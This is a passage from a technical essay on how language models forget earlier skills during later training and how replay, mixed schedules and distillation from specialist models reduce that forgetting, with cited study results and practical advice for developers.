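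The first two-weight example shows how such a small share can work. Training on B alone takes A's output from 2 to 1, but if the mix contains any A, training eventually reaches the weights (0, 2), which solve both tasks. With small steps and half the mix from A, A's output dips to 1.7 before it recovers. With only 5% from A, it dips to 1.2 and takes about four times as long to recover. A small replay share can therefore be enough in a long run, but a short run may end while A's output is still near its lowest point.

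### When replay helps the new task

Developers usually replay old material to protect old abilities, but Kotha and Liang found that it can also improve performance on the new material. They trained models with 150 million weights on general web text, plus 4 million tokens of mathematics, computer code or instruction-following examples. Total training was fixed at 4 billion tokens, so replaying old text in the final stage meant using less of it in the first.

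They express each gain as data efficiency. A figure of 2 means that the model without the change would have needed twice as much new data to do as well.

| New material | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay plus some new material from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

The first column of figures compares replay with ordinary fine-tuning, which restarts the learning rate and the optimizer for the new stage. The other two columns compare it with a stronger baseline that runs both stages on one continuous learning-rate schedule. That baseline alone was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning, a larger gain than replay added in any of the comparisons. This supports the essay's point about smooth transitions, though the gain was in learning new material rather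 than keeping old material.

Replay probably helps because 4 million tokens are few enough to memorise. Kotha and Liang found that repeating them too often made the model worse on unseen text of the same kind, and general text may slow that memorisation. Replay also helped models with 8 billion weights. Replaying instruction-following data raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and replaying general text raised accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

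The last column shows that replay can't fully replace early exposure. For mathematics and instructions, the best schedules moved some of the new material into pretraining and gained much more than replay alone. When three quarters of the code came in the first stage, replay no longer helped. A model that has already trained on a subject needs to change less later, so later training is less likely to disturb its other knowledge.

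### Replay from the model's own output

Outside users of a model often can't get its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues showed that text generated by the model can serve as a substitute, a form of pseudorehearsal that uses realistic text instead of random inputs. They trained a model with 2 million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. The model forgot nothing when they had a frozen copy of it generate examples of those tasks before each new stage and mixed these into the training data.

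How the model trains on old text matters too. It can learn to predict the text, as in pretraining, or it can learn to match the predictions that the old model makes for it. The second method penalises the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions,

$$\sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The sum is zero when the two models agree.

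Marek and colleagues compared the methods while training a version of Meta's Llama with a billion weights on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a document, this model generated text much like its pretraining data. Training it to match its original predictions prevented nearly all forgetting, whether the text came from the model itself or from another model's public training data. Training it to predict the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because it then had to learn that data as well as Verilog.

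Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but they required more training steps. Replay let small models train at a high learning rate, and so in fewer steps, without forgetting much. In these experiments, replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did, but it could not help a model that had run out of capacity.

### Choosing what to replay

At a fixed replay ratio, a developer can replay many facts once or a few facts many times. Replaying many different facts matters most when the model forgets facts one by one, and less when it loses access to many of them at once.

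Varying the wording of the facts also matters. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained a model with half a billion weights on biographies of invented people. When prompted with new wording, the model gave 83% of the details exactly if each person had five differently worded biographies, but only 3% if each had one. If the same holds for old facts, replaying them in varied words should preserve more than repeating one sentence. In a simplified one-layer model that they also analysed, penalties on changing the weights affected only the speed of forgetting, while replay changed the weights that training arrived at, much as it does in the two-weight example.

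A more direct approach is to replay whatever the model is currently losing. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, score every candidate text by

$$\text{current loss} - \text{reference loss}$$

For new text, the reference is a specialist model trained only on that text, so the score measures how much the model still has to learn. The score for old text measures how much the model has forgotten, because the reference is the original model. At each step, the program scores twice as many texts as it needs, half of them old, and trains the model on the highest-scoring half.

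Suppose a German article has a loss of 2.4 in the current model and 2.0 in the specialist, which gives it a score of 0.4. An English article whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.1 scores 0.1, so the model trains on the German one. Once the German article's loss has fallen to 2.05, its score is 0.05, and the model trains on the English article instead. Replay therefore starts at zero and grows as the model starts to forget.

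Thede and colleagues adapted models to legal text and to German. The table compares their method to a fixed replay ratio that performed about as well on the new material. Forgetting is the rise in loss on general text.

| Model and new material | Fixed ratio | Forgetting, fixed ratio | Forgetting, Replay on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 12 billion weights, legal | 10% | 0.125 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights, legal | 10% | 0.075 | 0.031 |
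| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights, German | 17% | 0.035 | 0.028 |

Replay on Demand does better because it directs replay to the material the model is forgetting. When Nemotron learned German with replay fixed at 32% of training, the most vulnerable categories of knowledge still had the largest losses. For each extra unit of loss that a category would have suffered without replay, 0.78 remained. With Replay on Demand, 0.39 remained, although replay made up only 24% of training. The method resembles a buffer that gives more space to rare classes, but it measures which material is being forgotten instead of estimating this from how often the material appeared.

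Thede and colleagues stress that a single run replaces a search over many ratios. However, the method also requires training the specialist beforehand until it stops improving, and scoring two texts for each one used. Its advantage on tests of abilities such as reasoning was also smaller for Qwen3.5, whose real pretraining data was unavailable.

### The same data in blocks or mixed

Replay studies vary how much old material a model sees again. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead kept the amount of data fixed and varied only its arrangement. They fine-tuned 12 models, with half a billion to 14 billion weights, on pairs of skills from competition mathematics.

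The study is more careful than most on this question. Chen and colleagues repeated their most striking comparisons and published the outcomes of 26 predictions they had registered in advance. Eighteen held and five failed. The study covers only supervised fine-tuning on problems with a single correct answer, and its theory predicted the direction of some effects but not their size.

Language models scored 4.8 percentage points higher when training interleaved two skills than when it covered them in separate blocks, and this held for all six pairs of skills. About three quarters of the difference arose because models trained in blocks forgot some of the first skill, which a test of only the second skill would not have shown. Doubling the amount of data raised scores by a similar amount, 4.6 points.

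The order of the skills mattered less than a single comparison suggested. The largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points, but two repetitions gave differences of 1.0 point in the same direction and 1.5 points in the opposite direction. Readers can therefore have some confidence that mixing beats blocking, but little in claims about the best order of blocks unless someone has rerun the experiment.

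Chen and colleagues also split a collection of problems at random and wrote the answers in the two halves under different but correct conventions. How the halves were arranged in training hardly affected accuracy, but it strongly affected which convention the model used. The share of answers in one convention shifted by 27 percentage points in one collection and 44 in another, compared with half a point when both halves used the same convention. Stating the convention in the input removed the effect, as one would expect of a context signal.

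### Reinforcement learning in sequence or mixed

Developers have defended both blocked and mixed schedules for reinforcement learning in recent technical reports. The models in *Nemotron-Cascade* train first on human preferences, then on following exact instructions, then on mathematics, programming and software repair. Much of the case for this order is practical. A program can check a mathematical answer far faster than it can run and test code, so mixing the two in a batch delays the mathematics until the code tests finish. Separate stages also let developers choose settings for each subject.

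Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA give several reasons why this sequence causes little forgetting. The model trains on its own answers, so old behaviours that still earn rewards keep appearing, whereas in supervised fine-tuning old examples do not reappear unless someone replays them. Training on different subjects also rewards many of the same qualities, such as accuracy and brevity. Finally, the developers kept the prompts of different stages distinct and moved from general skills to specialised ones.

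*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some independent support to the point about the model's own answers. It reports that a model learning to program from its own attempts kept more of its other abilities than one fine-tuned on a fixed set of a teacher's answers. But training on a model's own answers is a form of natural recurrence, so it protects only the abilities that the current prompts call for. For example, a model solving equations would get practice in explaining clearly but not in Basque.

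In the NVIDIA models, training on human preferences improved nearly every test score but lowered scores on following exact instructions, because the answers people prefer can conflict with strict rules. The next stage, which trains instruction following, could reverse that drop. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) acknowledged that a well-chosen sequence does not fully prevent abilities from drifting as the number of stages grows.

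*DeepSeek-V3.2*, by contrast, merges reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into one stage of reinforcement learning, and cites avoiding catastrophic forgetting as a reason. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also describes training on all tasks at once, whereas the company's earlier models were trained in separate stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that with a mixture, every update is informed by all the tasks. That model still has a separate stage for software engineering, because the attempts take so long to generate, followed by training on human preferences.

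*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the schedules directly, using a model with 30 billion weights. Scores for each subject are on a scale where 0 is the performance of the model before reinforcement learning and 1 is that of a specialist trained on that subject alone. The sequential model learned the subjects in the order of the columns.

| Method | Instructions | Mathematics | Software | Average |
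|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Distillation from specialists | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Mixed training did better than sequential training on average, but almost entirely because of mathematics. Mathematics accuracy fell during the software stage, which looks like interference, but the instruction skills learned first lasted through both later stages. The gap of 0.33 in mathematics also looks larger than it is because scores are scaled to the gain from specialist training. That gain was only about nine percentage points, so the gap amounts to three points, or about one problem in 30. Ma and colleagues tested only one order, and the method that performed best was their own.

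### Specialists trained apart and then combined

That method avoids the choice by training a separate copy of the model on each subject, so training one copy cannot overwrite what another has learned. A student model then learns from all the copies by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer to a prompt, the copy trained on that subject computes its own probabilities for every token of the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The prompts come from all subjects in a mixed order, so the student never trains for long on one subject.

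Developers adopted this approach widely during 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from specialists entirely replaced its predecessor's mixed stage. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe similar pipelines, with seven specialists in *Motif 3*. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes mixed reinforcement learning as a first step that provides a foundation for the specialists. *GLM-5* (2026) still uses sequential stages and reports that training this way can gradually degrade earlier skills. Its developers therefore add a final stage in which saved models from the earlier ones act as teachers.

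Specialist models for older subjects may no longer be available when a new subject arrives. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, studied this case with a model of 1.5 billion weights and five subjects. Averaged over 14 tests, the model scored 6.2 points lower when it learned from the specialists one after another than when it learned from all of them together. Qiu then replayed old prompts in every stage, with the model from the previous stage as their teacher. Seven replay steps per earlier subject in each stage recovered 5.8 points, about as much as a final repair stage that needed every saved model.

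Protecting earlier subjects this way takes much more replay as the sequence grows. Five stages require 70 replay steps, but 20 would require 1,330, because each new stage has more earlier subjects to revisit. When Qiu instead divided a fixed amount of replay among the earlier subjects, it recovered only 3.8 points. The larger amount of replay also lowered the score on the newest subject.

Mixing subjects in training protects only the subjects in the mix, so a student model that matches the specialists it learned from may still have got worse at problems that neither it nor they practised. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on narrow sets of mathematics problems. On harder problems outside that range, its score fell 15.7 points below its starting level after mixed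 reinforcement learning and 11.2 points below it after distillation from several specialists. Some decline was likely, because the harder tests were defined as those on which at least one specialist had got worse. But the model also lost 3.0 points on them when it learned from a larger model that was better at such problems.

### Models that keep learning after release

People's skills keep changing as they use them, but most released language models keep the same weights until the developer replaces them. A model can take notes or look up documents, but only a limited amount fits into its input at once. Updating the weights often, perhaps separately for each user, is costly, and it means the model trains on its experience in the order it arrives, without shuffling.

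*CAMR* (2026) studies an 8-billion-weight model as it learns from a stream of 150,000 facts. Each update combines a new fact with a handful of old ones. By the 100,000th fact, the model had replayed between 84% and 90% of the earlier facts at least once under each of three rules for choosing them. Replaying every earlier fact at every update would have taken about 5 billion presentations by then.

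With a fixed replay budget, each old fact is replayed less often as the number of facts grows. If the program replays four old facts at random with each new one, a given fact returns about every 250 updates when there are 1,000 facts, but about every 25,000 when there are 100,000. For the model to keep learning indefinitely, replay would therefore have to become more selective, or the facts more resistant to forgetting.

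A model must also be able to use the facts it retains. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that a model trained repeatedly on one statement could recite it but often could not apply it or combine it with other facts. Eight times as much of the same training did not help. Training on varied restatements worked better, as it had with the biographies, so a model that learns from its users may need to rephrase what they say before training on it.

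### Choosing a schedule and checking for loss

Shuffling is enough when all the material is available before training begins. Material on rare subjects may need extra copies, because shuffling spreads it out without making it more common. If a developer knows which specialised subject will matter later, pretraining should include some material on it.

When new material arrives later, replaying a small share of the old data helps guard against forgetting with little extra training, and it may improve the new skill if the new data is scarce. A share of 5% is reasonable to try first, but the German experiments suggest that a large change of material can require 25% or more. If the original data is unavailable, the model's own output is a good substitute, preferably with a penalty for departing from the old predictions. A small model that has trained on a very large amount of text may need more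 weights rather than replay.

A block at the end of training makes sense when the latest material should override what came before, as when a fact has changed or the model has to adopt one of several formats. It can also be the only practical choice for tasks that are slow to run. If the old and new answers both remain correct in different situations, the training data should make clear which situation applies.

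To detect losses, developers need to set aside old material before the new stage and test the model on it afterwards, scoring each category separately because an average can hide serious damage. In Qiu's experiments, one way of merging the specialists' weights gave a higher average score than any trained model, but the merged model responded safely to only 20% of a set of harmful requests. The tests should also include rare subjects, the skill trained first and problems harder than those in training. When differences are small, developers should run each schedule several times, since a single rerun can reverse the result. Where a score has collapsed, a short period of retraining will show whether there are relearning savings. If there are, a brief repair stage may be enough.
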